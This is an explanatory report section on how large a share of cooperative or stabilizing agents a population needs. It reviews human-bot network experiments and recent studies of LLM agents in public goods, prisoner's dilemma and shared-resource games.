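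These thresholds depend on the strength of selection, the structure of the network and the rule agents use to copy each other. In a version with an infinite population, weaker selection lowered the stag hunt's tipping point from about 29 percent to 7 percent, and very strong selection eliminated it. In networks with a few highly connected agents, even the prisoner's dilemma had a tipping point, at about 25 percent. Under another standard copying rule, all three games had a tipping point. Nobody seems to have measured which rule best describes the owners of AI agents, so the type of game is a better guide than the percentages.

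### Bots that set an example for people

Experiments with people suggest that a good example influences others, but only at short range. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed 24 players in networks where each had five neighbors. In every round, players chose how many of their 10 points to contribute to a pool that benefited themselves and their neighbors. In some games, a computer controlled four of the players (17 percent) and always contributed all 10 points for each.

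When the researchers spread the four computer-controlled players out so that nearly every person was next to exactly one, people contributed more. When the computer-controlled players contributed nothing, people contributed less. So people behaved as conditional cooperators, which could either raise or lower their contributions.

Suri and Watts then placed the four generous players in two adjacent pairs. People next to two of them contributed less than people next to one, apparently because so much generosity tempted them to free-ride. People two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in games without computer-controlled players. This contradicts an earlier claim that cooperation spreads three steps through a network, which partly motivated Masuda's model.

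If a stabilizing agent influences only its direct neighbors, every other agent needs one next to it. When each agent has five neighbors, at least one agent in six must be stabilizing, and that minimum is enough only with careful placement. Placing the same share at random would leave about 40 percent of agents without a stabilizing neighbor.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested several kinds of bots, which were simple programs that took part as players. Groups of 16 people played for 30 rounds. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbor to give each neighbor 10 cents, or pay nothing. A few randomly chosen pairs could also form or cut a link. Without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65.1 to 36.4 percent.

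The researchers then gave each person a link to one bot. Bots that always cooperated made no material difference, and neither did bots that played tit-for-tat. Other bots always cooperated and also offered their human neighbor an extra chance to change partners. The result depended on which change they offered:

| Option the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
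| Form or cut a link with someone chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Form a link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cut a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that offered people links to cooperators failed because defectors accepted the links too and gained more people to exploit. Bots that offered to cut links with defectors helped cooperators form clusters. The cooperators eventually earned more than the defectors because they mostly met one another instead of being paired at random. Offering to cut links still worked when people knew which players were bots.

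There were as many bots as people, although each bot had only one link. In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis placed a single bot with five links among 16 people, making it 5.9 percent of the group. The bot cut its links to defectors and looked for cooperators. It then offered its cooperating neighbors the chance to do the same and, once they had no defectors left, to link to another cooperator. Cooperation again rose significantly compared with groups without a bot.

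This is perhaps the closest match in a social dilemma to the single car on the ring. However, each condition had only eight groups. The bot used only local information, but unlike the human players, it could offer people changes to their links that they couldn't have made themselves. On an online marketplace, the operator usually has that power, or an agent whose job is to recommend partners.

### Why slightly random bots helped

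Bots can do more in coordination problems, where everyone wants the same outcome and nobody gains by misbehaving. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), for example, groups filled 20 positions in a network, and each player chose one of three colors. The group succeeded when no two neighbors had the same color. Players saw only their neighbors' colors, had five minutes, and earned more the faster the group finished.

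In some groups, bots replaced three of the people, or 15 percent of the group. Each bot picked a color at random 0, 10 or 30 percent of the time and otherwise chose the color that minimized conflicts with its neighbors. The researchers placed the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones, or random ones.

Only one of the nine combinations clearly helped. When bots that acted randomly 10 percent of the time held the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups succeeded, with a median time of 103.1 seconds. Without bots, 20 of 30 groups succeeded, with a median time of 232.4 seconds.

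Randomness helped because groups got stuck. Two neighbors might share a color, but neither could switch without creating at least as many conflicts elsewhere, so neither had a good reason to move. A random choice briefly made things slightly worse, but it forced the neighbors to reconsider and could lead to a full solution. Bots without randomness reduced the number of conflicts but made the stuck ones last longer, while bots that were 30 percent random unsettled the whole group. Bots that were 10 percent random also changed how people played with one another, including people with no link to a bot.

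*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* later found the same trade-off in groups with no people. The agents needed some randomness to find a solution, but with too much they never settled.

Randomness helps a population that has settled into a poor arrangement by accident, but it isn't a general way to stabilize agents. It is unlikely to help in a prisoner's dilemma, where agents defect because they gain by it, and a car that sped up and slowed down at random would make traffic worse.

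### What happens when owners copy the most successful agents

Results from people may not carry over to LLM agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma that hundreds of people had played on a network. The models' cooperation levels differed widely. Even the model closest to the human average responded to its neighbors' behavior differently than people did.

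Memory can also work against cooperation, although tit-for-tat depends on it. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around and played a prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. They cooperated 90 percent of the time with no record of past rounds, 26 percent with one remembered round per partner and 8 percent with three. The agents' written reasons became more negative as the record grew. When the researchers removed the agents' personality scores, cooperation mostly survived, so the effect may be specific to this setup.

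Willis and colleagues studied much larger populations. They had three small commercial models write strategies for three games, then turn each strategy into code. Half the prompts asked for a cooperative attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. This produced 9,216 strategies. Because they were programs, hundreds could play together with little compute.

They then simulated 512 users, each with an agent. After every set of games, each user compared their payoff with a randomly chosen user's and tended to switch to that user's model and attitude if the other payoff was higher. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the outcome depended heavily on the size of the groups that played together. In the table, welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0 percent) to the best (100 percent).

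| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters in the public goods game, where each contributed point doubles and the whole group shares the result equally. In a group of 4, a contributor gets back half of each point and loses 0.5 points overall. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only about 0.03 points and loses 0.97. Small groups also vary more. Some consist entirely of cooperators and do very well, which gives other users a reason to copy them, but a random group of 64 almost never consists entirely of cooperators.

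Willis and colleagues also varied the share of cooperative strategies directly, without any copying between users. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for two of the three models when the cooperative share fell to around 40 percent. Many of their cooperative strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round, so once too few did, the cooperative agents stopped as well. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well even in all-selfish groups, because its "selfish" strategies still contributed fairly often. But when 64 of its agents shared a resource, even an all-cooperative group reached only about 50 percent of the possible welfare.

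These are the most direct measurements of the threshold share of cooperators for LLM agents in a dilemma, and 40 percent is far above 5 percent. The agents tested were fixed programs with only two possible actions and no way to communicate, so agents that can negotiate might need fewer cooperators.

### Leading by example when agents don't adapt

A good example helps only if other agents follow it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five production models. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a fair share of 20 per player, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept.

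Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk, although at low risk the group would have done better on average by contributing nothing. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero. When the researchers asked in separate calls which choice had the higher payoff, several models answered correctly but contributed the same amount as before.

The models responded to their partners, but often by exploiting generous ones. GPT-5.6 Luna usually contributed about 20 units when it played with copies of itself, but 4.5 when it played with five partners that always gave the maximum. Giving less was sensible because the pool would reach its target anyway, but it is the opposite of following the partners' example. Qwen3-235B gave more to partners that contributed nothing than to partners that gave the maximum.

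A minority could still help by contributing more itself. Groups of six Qwen3 agents almost always missed the target because nearly all of the agents stopped contributing in the last round. Replacing one of them with Grok 4.20, which tends to contribute far more than its share, made most groups succeed. Grok made up for the others' shortfall but didn't improve their behavior. It also earned less than they did, since agents that contribute less than others in their group keep more.

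Groups that contributed exactly enough had no such margin. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave its fair share almost every time, and groups made up only of its copies always reached the target. Groups with one Qwen3 agent among five Gemini agents reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Leading by example therefore looks like a weak strategy among agents this rigid. A few agents can contribute extra to a shared fund that needs a fixed total, but they can't save a shared resource by taking less if the others take whatever they leave. The same rigidity may also keep agents that contribute by default contributing alongside defectors, whereas cooperation among people tends to break down. A developer who builds in a cooperative default might therefore achieve more than a minority that tries to persuade other agents, at least until owners replace the cooperative model with one that earns more.

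Whether owners would do so depends on whom they compare themselves with. When Huynh and colleagues simulated copying within a single group of six, the smallest contributor won, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 randomly mixed into groups of six, the fair-share model won at moderate and high risk. This seems to conflict with the results of Willis and colleagues, but they enlarged the groups rather than the population, which made each agent's effect on the outcome tiny. In a group of six, a free-rider often causes its own group to fail.

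### Penalties, and the share needed to enforce them

A minority could also punish defectors. Suppose that stabilizing agents make up 5 percent of a population playing single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each inspects one random agent per round. Each agent has about a 5 percent chance of being inspected. When nearly everyone cooperates, defecting gains 2 points, so the penalty would have to exceed 40 points, eight times the largest payoff in the game. If 25 percent of agents inspected others, the penalty would only have to exceed 8 points. A small minority can therefore enforce cooperation only if it imposes very large penalties or inspects many agents. It also needs the authority to take points from agents that belong to others.

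In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 10 agents that harvested a shared, regrowing resource. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish others who took too much. In a version with simple rule-following agents, cooperation collapsed when punishment was switched off after 15 rounds. Well-behaved agents that rely on penalties to stabilize a population would therefore have to keep enforcing them.

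Gupta and colleagues also compared altruistic, selfish and evenly mixed populations. Among the rule-following agents, altruists lasted longest when the resource grew back slowly. When it grew back quickly, mixed populations did best, and altruists did worse than selfish agents because they harvested too little and starved. Altruism didn't help agents that misjudged how much restraint the resource needed, just as a stabilizing car does harm if it misjudges the speed of traffic.

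With LLM agents, the share of altruists mattered less than the choice of model. In the fast-growing environment, the choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in how long populations survived, and the share of altruists explained 2 percent. In the slow-growing environment, altruists helped populations of larger models last longer, while smaller models exhausted the resource early regardless of their instructions.

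Voting on a shared rule helped populations survive longer than copying successful agents did. Gupta and colleagues tested versions in which LLM agents could vote on a common limit, see how well others were doing, or do neither. Populations that could only vote survived for 27 of 50 rounds on average, and the ones among them that began with selfish instructions survived for 38. Populations that could only learn from successful agents lasted about 18 rounds, compared with 16 for those that could do neither. But a well-behaved 5 percent can't arrange such a vote alone, because it needs every agent to take part and somebody to announce the result.
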